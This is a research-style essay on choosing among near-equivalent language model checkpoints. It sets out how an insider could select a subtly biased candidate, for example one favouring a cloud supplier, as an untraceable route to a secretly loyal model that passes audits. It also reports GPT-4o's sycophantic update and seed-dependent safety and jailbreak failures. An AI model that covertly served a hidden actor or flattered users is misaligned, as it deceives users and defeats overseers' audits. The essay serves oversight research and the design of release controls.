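# Choosing among near-equivalent AI model checkpoints as cover for releasing a biased model

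## What a release team chooses between, and why the choice could be abused

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus the code that uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. A developer sets the weights by training, in which a program works through huge amounts of text and adjusts the numbers slightly at each step to improve the model's predictions. A training project usually produces several candidate models, and somebody has to decide which one to release to the public. Several candidates may score about the same on the developer's tests but behave differently on matters the tests don't cover.

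Choosing among near-equivalent checkpoints is legitimate and hard to avoid. But an insider who wants the released model to lean a certain way can argue for the candidate that already does and offer an ordinary technical reason. There is no known published case or experiment in which someone selected language model checkpoints to serve a hidden loyalty. The closest experiments use smaller models that predict things such as loan repayment, and it is unclear how far their results apply to language models.

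### Where the candidates come from

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, so a long run produces many, and the last is not always the best. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that scores on particular tasks rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints. These swings make it harder to pick a model, especially when the developer judges a run by its final steps.

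Repeating a training run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, produces another candidate. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied three sources of randomness in small neural networks: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained 100 models for each setting and concluded that models with indistinguishable test scores are still not interchangeable.

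Training runs that use the same random seed can still produce different models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, point out that training is non-deterministic, so an auditor who repeats a run may fail to reproduce it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an open search system, reports four runs of one fine-tuning recipe, three of them with the same seed, and measures how much the resulting models varied.

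Training also proceeds in stages. The software behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, supports pretraining on broad text, midtraining on a smaller and more selective mix, an extension to longer documents, and fine-tuning on example answers. Each stage starts from a checkpoint of the previous one, so one checkpoint can lead to several candidates. A team that tries three midtraining mixes and fine-tunes each with four seeds has twelve finished models, in addition to the intermediate checkpoints.

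Developers can make still more candidates without any further training. Weight averaging means taking several checkpoints or runs and averaging their weights, number by number, into a single model. One common form is the exponential moving average (EMA), a running average of the weights during training that counts recent steps most. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, gives the rule:

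new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the current weights make up 10 per cent of the average, the weights one step earlier 9 per cent, the weights two steps earlier 8.1 per cent, and so on. The latest seven steps therefore account for about half of the average. With β = 0.999, the latest 700 steps or so account for half. The developer picks β, and each value gives a slightly different model from the same run.

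Averaging checkpoints from different points in one run reduces noise and, according to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), gives a stronger model with very little added computation. Averaging several runs gives one model whose weights are the mean of theirs, which tends to cancel the random quirks of any single run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the Olmo series, describes a test of this on six mixes of training data. For each mix, the developers averaged three checkpoints trained on the same data in different orders, and the average always matched or beat the best of the three. The model behind the Greenhouse project's headline result is likewise an equal average of its four runs.

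Someone must decide which checkpoints go into an average. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) compares an average of the twelve highest-ranking checkpoints of one run with an average of twelve drawn from three branches. Twelve saved checkpoints could be combined into 4,083 different equal-weight averages of two or more, though no team would test them all and many would behave much alike. The candidate pool is the set of checkpoints, repeated runs and averaged models from which a release could come.

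### When two candidates count as equally good

Release tests rule out some checkpoints, but random error in the scores is often enough to leave more than one candidate. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points, so a checkpoint that scores half a point lower may be just as good. Testing both on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but does not eliminate it.

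Researchers call the models that remain a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film of 1950, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought it into statistical modelling in 2001, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi recount in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define the set as every model f for which

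L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

L(f) is the model's loss, a measure of its error on data held back from training. L* is the loss of the best model, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the best candidate has a loss of 2.000 and the team sets ε at 0.01. The limit is then 2.020, so candidates with losses of 2.012 and 2.019 are in the set and one with a loss of 2.031 is not. Halving ε lowers the limit to 2.010, which leaves only the best candidate. Whoever sets ε therefore affects how many candidates the team can choose from.

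The form of the tolerance also affects which models qualify. Apicella and colleagues add ε to the best loss, while Chou and colleagues multiply the best loss by 1 + ε. If the best model gets 10 per cent of test items wrong, a tolerance of 0.01 admits models with up to 11 per cent errors under addition and up to 10.1 per cent under multiplication. A reviewer who hears that a candidate was "within 1 per cent of the best" should ask which method the team used.

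Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues work with what they call the empirical Rashomon set, the near-best models among those someone has trained. A release team can likewise choose only among trained checkpoints. These are near-equivalent when they score within a stated tolerance of the best one on the tests that decide the release.

Ganesh and colleagues give a definition of "multiplicity" that suits language models, whose release depends on many tests. Two models belong to the same set if they differ by less than a threshold on every performance measure. Models in the same set show multiplicity if they differ by more than a threshold on some other measure that matters in use. For a language model, that other measure could be any trait (a measurable tendency, such as favouring one political party) that the release tests do not score.

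In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between models with equal scores to underspecification, the condition in which a training procedure can return many models that test equally well but behave differently in use. If the procedure responds only to the test score, which of these models it returns is arbitrary, and changing the random seed can be enough to produce a different one.

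Two hypothetical models, A and B, are trained with the same recipe and data but different random seeds. Each answers 850 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. The benchmark covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not which cloud-computing company a business should hire. When each model is asked 100 questions of that kind, A recommends one particular supplier 50 times and B recommends it 62 times. Nobody trained B to recommend the supplier more often, and the difference does not appear in the benchmark scores.

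D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a defect that comes from the training data itself, which identically trained models would be expected to share. A shared defect may be serious, but it is no use to someone who can only choose among the candidates, because they all have it.

### How an insider could use the choice

Suppose A and B are the last two candidates. One member of the release team, who has a say in the decision and wants the supplier to do well, has privately asked both the cloud-computing questions and found that B favours the supplier. They recommend B and give a true reason, such as B's slightly better score on one coding test or the fact that it came from the run the team had expected to use. Their colleagues have no cause to object. The insider has not changed the model or lied about it, and if someone later discovers the bias, the insider can truthfully say that it arose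 by chance.

Chou and colleagues define soft manipulation as running many plausible training procedures and picking, from the honestly trained results, the model that gives the desired output. They call editing the weights of a finished model hard manipulation. They assume that developers avoid outright fabrication because the penalties for discovery are severe. Soft manipulation suits such developers because they can truthfully document it as "model search".

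Other kinds of tampering leave evidence that an investigator might find. Poisoning adds harmful examples to the training data, and they stay in the data set, although Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks whose examples get past filters. Crude edits to the weights can make the loss jump noticeably from the values the developer logged at earlier checkpoints. Swapping the approved file for another changes the checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Selection leaves none of these traces, because the data is clean, the weights are the ones that training produced, and the approved file is the one that ships.

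An insider who only chooses among checkpoints can do less than one who trains a bias into the model, because choosing can only find tendencies that some candidate already has. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce, say, a model that obeys a secret password. The experiments in *Distill to Detect* (2026) also involve a chosen checkpoint, but they are a different case because the researchers took it from a run in which they had deliberately trained the model to be biased.

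A team can also release B with no ill intent. It may never have tested for the trait, or it may have chosen B because customers preferred its answers in trials, and got the bias towards the supplier as a side effect. Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effects, conventional ones, made out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, such as the seed. They add that most real choices are a mixture. The seed is an arbitrary choice when the run begins, but it becomes an intentional one once someone has measured its effect and chooses a model accordingly. The searcher doesn't have to be human, as Chou and colleagues include coding agents that compare models to optimise some metric.

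From outside, these cases can look identical, with the same scores and the same wording in the memo. They differ in what the person arguing for B knew and didn't disclose. Commercial motives make the distinction harder to draw. A developer that sells cloud services might openly prefer the candidate that recommends them, and customers could fairly complain, but they would know about the preference. A manager who steers the choice the same way because of a private shareholding is hiding the motive.

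Secretly choosing a checkpoint because it benefits a particular actor comes close to what researchers call a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries. Its abstract calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and B fits that definition. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have intentionally caused the orientation. B would not qualify under that wording, because its bias arose by chance and only its selection was intentional. It seems reasonable to count B anyway, because users face the same undisclosed bias either way.

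Banerjee and Aarne use the term more narrowly, for models that scheme on their own initiative to serve an attacker. B would be closer to their mildest category, systematic ideological bias, which they consider easy to detect by questioning a model repeatedly on politically sensitive topics. That works when evaluators think of the right topic, but a test of political bias would miss a twelve-point lean in advice about cloud suppliers.

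Neither the abstract by Kwon and colleagues nor Forethought's summary of their research agenda lists the choice among checkpoints as a route to a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne do not name it either. They rank poisoned training data as the main danger and also discuss edited weights and swapped models. They warn that senior executives can often override security controls and may influence internal reviews. Before a deployment, they want several people to authorise it, independent staff to verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint, and logs of who approved it and what testing took place. Those logs would identify the approver, but not necessarily the candidates that the team passed over. A checkpoint chosen because an insider argued for it would also pass the verification, since it would be the authorised one.

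## How developers choose a release candidate in practice

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) call choosing among several final candidates "a very common scenario" in language model development. Some of them work at Cohere, which trains and sells language models, so they are describing their own industry. They say a developer typically ends up with variants that differ in their fine-tuning methods or training settings. These variants perform similarly overall, but each does better on different tasks. Choosing the official one often involves a compromise across many tests, and a clear lead on one prominent test can tip the decision.

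### Private testing on a public leaderboard

One such test is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they traced 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. A separate Arena leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43.

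Singh and colleagues consider their counts conservative. But a private variant is not necessarily a release candidate. Cohere submitted four variants in the same period as experiments for the paper, and some of Meta's may also have been trials that nobody meant to release. Because the researchers had no access to the final scores of Meta's variants, they could show that Meta had many versions running, but not how it chose among them.

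Their experiments with Cohere's models show more clearly how much a leaderboard can help with such a choice. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, without telling the Arena that the two copies were identical. One scored 1052 (±21/22) and the other 1069 (±19/23), with the error range on each side given in brackets. Four other models scored between them.

They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached the final round on Cohere's internal measures, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 (±29/25) and the other 1059 (±18/23), with nine models between them.

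On the Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55 per cent of the votes between the two models. The error ranges overlap slightly, so some of that gap may be luck, and the identical copies differed by 17 points through luck alone. A single pair of finalists also can't show how large such gaps usually are. Cohere's own tests had rated both finalists highly, but it could still have truthfully said that one outranked nine models that the other did not. A reviewer who is given an Arena score as the reason for a choice should ask how many scores the team collected, because the best of several tends to be too high.

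### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One release decision that went wrong has an unusually full public record. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

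OpenAI builds updates of this kind from many small changes to training. Staff test the changes separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. The changes in the April update included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

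Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things. Its safety tests could block a release at the time, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Experienced staff also talk with each new model, which they call "vibe checks". These testers know the company's written principles for model behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that their work involves "judgment and taste". A small share of users then receive the new model in an A/B test, which compares how groups of users respond to different versions. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy.

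Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI compared new versions of GPT-4o. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many versions from slightly different recipes, and the company narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those finalists, users preferred the responses of a version that staff came to call HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the company.

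The vibe check, however, went against HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

In OpenAI's account, the testers identified the problem less clearly. It says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had good test results and launched the model despite its experts' impressions. Within a week, OpenAI was calling this "the wrong call".

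Users complained straight away. That Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March known as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But the company did not want to go back further and lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding. In this second choice, OpenAI appears to have knowingly accepted some sycophancy in return for a more capable model.

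The release of HH was a mistake. Neither account suggests sabotage, or that anyone wanted a flattering model for a private purpose. HH also won the A/B tests, possibly because people enjoyed the flattery, so the case differs from a choice between two models that tie on every test. Its sycophancy came at least partly from the training recipe, since the company later concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

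Even so, the tests left a lot of room for discretion. OpenAI had reasonable grounds both to launch and to wait, and neither account mentions a rule, agreed beforehand, for what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Someone with a hidden reason to want HH could have made the same case for it as people who trusted the A/B results.

The company also found out quickly because the flattery was obvious. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. A model with a slight bias towards one cloud supplier is unlikely to provoke such complaints, because each user sees only a few of its answers, and any one of them could be good advice.

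OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an opt-in early trial for users. Those rules might well have stopped HH. But giving more weight to testers' impressions creates another opening for abuse, because a tester with a private motive could object to a candidate on grounds that others can't easily check. OpenAI has since cancelled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over researchers' safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's automated news roundup *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026).

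### Seeds, merges and stopping points in published models

Some developers of open models publish scores for the individual runs behind a release, so outsiders can see how close the candidates were. The Allen Institute for AI does this in *Olmo 3*. For the version with 32 billion weights, it ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and kept the average of the two resulting models. The scores, out of 100, were as follows.

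| Model | Maths | Code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| Second run | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of both | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

The two runs scored nearly the same. A team choosing between them would have had to decide whether a 1.4-point lead in maths mattered more than a 0.9-point lead in code, and could have defended either answer. Averaging made that decision unnecessary, because the average beat both runs on all five measures.

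The result is not always so clear. For the 32-billion-parameter version of the previous model, OLMo 2, the developers averaged four midtraining runs. The average led in maths and code, but on multiple-choice questions outside science it scored 84.2, slightly below the 84.5 of one of the four runs. Using the average was sensible, but the developers still had to judge which scores mattered.

The number of runs averaged also varies from model to model. The institute averaged three runs for the smaller OLMo 2, four for the larger OLMo 2 and two for the larger Olmo 3. It used a single run for the smaller Olmo 3 because early experiments at that size had not shown similar gains from merging. These may all be good engineering decisions, but an outsider cannot tell from past practice whether a release built from two runs should have included a third.

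The developers made a comparable judgement about the training data. They tried five candidate mixes for midtraining, and separately trained models on lopsided mixes to see what the models would lose. A model trained on a mix heavy in maths and code scored 60.8 in maths and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. With the mix they eventually chose, the scores were 57.3 and 77.4. They described their final mix as a healthy balance. A developer building a specialist maths model could reasonably have chosen the mix heavy in maths and code.

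Fine-tuning produced more candidates. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced a method of averaging fine-tuned runs called "model soups", and the Olmo developers used a version of it for the model that reasons step by step before answering. For the larger model, they first trained four candidates, each with a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The four runs took 36 hours in parallel, and evaluating and merging checkpoints and confirming the choice took about 12 more hours.

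Like OpenAI, the Olmo team supplements benchmark scores with human impressions. It used the scores to shortlist checkpoints, then asked each one a series of "vibe-test" questions to inform the final selection. The team chose a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. It used the same kind of questions after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

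The random error in benchmark scores varies widely from test to test. The Olmo developers repeated their evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and about 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point lead on GPQA could easily disappear if the team reran the test, while the same lead on MMLU probably would not. Someone who argues for a candidate because it won "on the benchmarks" might be relying on a lead of either kind.

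Two recipes can produce the same overall score but different strengths. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a family of models adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The developers compared merging with preference tuning, which trains on better and worse answers and was also used for Olmo. In the model with 14 billion weights, adding preference tuning before merging left the overall score unchanged but slightly changed which skills the model was good at. In the 8-billion-weight model, each method alone reached the same overall score, and combining them raised it slightly. Merging became unstable in the models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights, where preference tuning worked better, and neither method helped the smallest model. The developers therefore chose a separate final recipe for each size.

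Merging can also combine models with different specialities. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that it merged models to give a single model expert-level performance across a range of capabilities. The developer also chooses how much each model contributes to such a merge.

Developers must also decide when to stop training. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe how they changed their plan near the end of a training run on about 27 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The learning rate was still falling quite steeply when the planned stage ended, so they added 1.58 trillion tokens of training at a constant rate. They then tried one last stage of about 0.3 trillion tokens, in which the rate fell to zero, but discarded the resulting checkpoints because they showed no clear improvement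 on benchmarks.

This is a real example of a choice between near-equivalent checkpoints, and the developers deserve credit for reporting a stage they discarded. They replaced an earlier checkpoint only if a later one was clearly better. A team that shipped the last checkpoint unless it was clearly worse might have released a different model on the same evidence.

After the first release of the larger reasoning model, the Olmo developers continued their best run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, for another 21 days, from 750 steps to 2,300. They stopped because they had run out of computing capacity, although performance was still improving. Between the first release and the second, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, which rates chat responses, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The point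 at which computing capacity runs out can therefore affect a released model's behaviour in ways nobody chose.

The measure used to rank checkpoints also matters. *Trajectory Soup*, a study of averaging methods rather than a particular release, ranked checkpoints by their accuracy on validation data held back from training. It cautions that ranking the same checkpoints by validation loss would be a different method, and that its results do not show whether the two rankings would agree. It also used the same validation signal to rank the checkpoints and to choose how many to average, so its reported score is not fully independent of the selection. A release team that settles on its measure after seeing several rankings has more freedom in choosing a checkpoint than its final report would suggest.

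### What the published accounts leave out

OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch HH, but neither its account nor the newspaper's identifies who made the final decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a handful of finalists but give no exact number, and nobody has published the scores of the versions that lost. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another finalist was almost as popular and less sycophantic. If one was, releasing it would have been much easier for OpenAI than holding back the whole update.

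The other cases have similar but smaller gaps. *Olmo 3* does not specify, in its section on fine-tuning, who judged the vibe-test answers or how far a good impression could make up for a lower score. Droste and colleagues explain why they discarded their last stage, but not how large an improvement would have counted as clear. The public knows about Meta's 27 variants because outside researchers were sampling contests on the Arena.

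OpenAI's description of its pre-launch checks also mentions no test of whether a model favours a particular company or political party. If a company does not measure such a trait in any of its final candidates, its records will not show whether the one it released was unusual. A reviewer would have to test the rejected models, if the company had kept them.

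## How much models from the same training recipe differ

A reviewer who tested the rejected models would expect some differences between them by chance alone. Researchers measure those differences by running one training recipe several times and changing only the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2020 and found that models with nearly equal scores on the main test could score very differently on other tests.

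The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and tested each on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. (Typically, about two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The researchers then ran "stress tests" on badly degraded versions of the photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in more varied settings. They did the same with 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network, which started from one pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

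| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | Big Transfer, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread among ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ImageNet, but only about three times as large on photographs with changed brightness. The correlations between a model's ImageNet score and its scores on the degraded photographs were too weak to distinguish from zero. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

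D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that diagnoses eye disease and ten of one that classifies skin conditions. The eye models varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, and the small size of that test did not easily explain this. The skin models varied more within some skin types than overall. The extra variation looked real for one of these types, but for another it was no larger than chance would produce in a small group of patients.

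### General ability in language models

Language models trained with the same recipe often get fairly similar scores on standard tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size mostly scored alike on multiple-choice tests. Only two final models were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training.

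Models with similar total scores did not always get the same questions right. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa between runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5 on two science tests.

Some larger models show the same stability in their average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, whose averages over several tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a separate grammar test, scores from the same recipe varied by 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, whose accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks. Scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for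 a passage, so comparing the runs on HellaSwag alone would understate their differences.

Fixing one source of randomness in training only slightly reduces how much the resulting models differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the standard deviation in loss across five runs of a 300-million-weight model. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. A developer who always used the same data order would therefore have almost as varied a set of models to choose from.

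Checkpoints from a single run vary too. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 1-billion-weight models, changing the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Tests with widely varying scores across these models also tended to have widely varying scores across the last checkpoints of one run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of a 1-billion-weight model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. Teams that can't afford to repeat a run can therefore use its late checkpoints to find out which tests are unreliable.

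### Biases, political leanings and refusals

Someone choosing a model for a hidden reason would care about its traits, but fewer experiments have measured how traits vary between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 billion and 11 billion weights, using three seeds each. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the MMLU knowledge test did. Some biases hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

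To find out where the biases came from, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of the two models. Each model's pattern of biases still resembled those of models with the same pretraining more than those of models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of two other model families that outside developers had fine-tuned. This suggests that someone choosing among fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model would mostly find similar biases. However, the experiment compared different pretrained models and did not repeat either one's pretraining with a new seed.

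Political leanings can vary more noticeably. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. Their agreement score is

agreement = D ÷ (D + R)

where D is the number of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority and R the number that match the Republican one. A model with 60 answers of the first kind and 40 of the second scores 0.6, and a score of 0.5 means that it favours neither party. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights by five different sequences of methods, using 11 mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. They ran everything with three seeds.

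The typical standard deviation between seeds varied from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and training methods. At the upper end, a recipe that is neutral on average could easily produce one model at 0.42 and another at 0.58. The training data mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues varied the mixture from all Republican to all Democratic answers, one model's score went from 0.00 to 0.99. Scores on eight general benchmarks did not change systematically with the mixture, so a release team relying on such tests could easily miss a political lean.

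The political figures warrant caution for two reasons. Liu and colleagues trained their models directly on opinion questions, which is unlike ordinary fine-tuning. The models also seem to have learned to prefer particular option numbers, not just opinions, because reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of the training mixture. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from the question format.

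A model's safety after fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless instruction data and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that they fulfilled. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a model with 1 billion weights fulfilled 73 per cent with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Two developers who followed the same recipe could have reported noticeably different levels of safety.

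Another experiment on refusals, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), compares 150 models with 1 billion weights each. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with two different seeds. They recorded how often each version failed to refuse each prompt in a large set of harmful requests, and calculated the correlation in these rates between models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of failures.

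Pairs of models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984, even though their safety training used different seeds. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the data also differed. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the resulting models matched the original pattern barely better than models from a run with a new seed would have.

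The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the seed used in safety training. These shares are rough, with a plausible range of 12 to 70 per cent for the data. But they suggest that two models can fail equally often but on different requests, which a single overall safety score would not reveal.

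How much of this variation an insider can use depends on which training stages the developer repeats. If all the finalists come from one pretraining run, the correlation of 0.984 is the better guide, and their refusal patterns may be almost the same. A developer who branches off late in pretraining may have a more varied pool. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which models that shared all but the last 1 per cent of their pretraining text refused differently after identical safety training.

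### Telling different models from noisy tests

Two models can get different scores without being different in any lasting way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. A test also contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. When another model marks the answers, its marking can be inconsistent.

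Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a single model's answers vary. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights and collected 20 answers to each request from each model. He varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed for that choice, which is unrelated to the seeds used in training. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of requests received answers with at least two different verdicts, such as refusal and full compliance.

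At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, but the verdicts still changed for 5 to 12 per cent of requests. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to the model that marked the answers. For one of the four models, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the marking alone.

Fraser and colleagues collected the answers behind their most extreme case at a temperature of 0.7, and when they tested a single model five times at that temperature, its score varied. The gap between 73 and 82 per cent therefore combines differences between the trained models with random variation in their answers. To account for this variation, Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to every prompt, checked how closely each model's odd-numbered answers matched its even-numbered ones, and used the result to correct the correlations between models.

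Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a formula that separates two kinds of noise in a model's score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from different answers to the same question. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both always repeat their answers exactly, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since the standard deviation of such a score is about 5 questions. Retraining the models with new seeds and testing them on the same 100 questions would not reveal this data variance.

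Error bars based only on the number of questions can also be too narrow. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. The error bar calculated from the benchmark's 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, but the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. A developer comparing two recipes with one run each could easily have mistaken a lucky seed for a better recipe.

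The same reasoning applies to the two hypothetical models that recommend a cloud supplier 50 and 62 times out of 100. The standard error of that 12-point difference is about 7 points, so it could be luck. If the rates stayed the same over 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points, and luck would very rarely produce a difference that large. Wang recommends giving both models the same questions and averaging several answers to each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this reduces the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

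### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) investigated whether a model that does unusually well on one test also does so on another. He trained the same network 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and a few runs exceeded 95 per cent.

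Jordan then divided the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, so picking a model for its high score would have gained almost nothing.

The explanation is that the runs made nearly independent errors. For each photograph i, let eᵢ be the share of runs that classify it wrongly. If every error were an independent coin toss with that probability, the variance of the score on n photographs would be

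(1/n²) × the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

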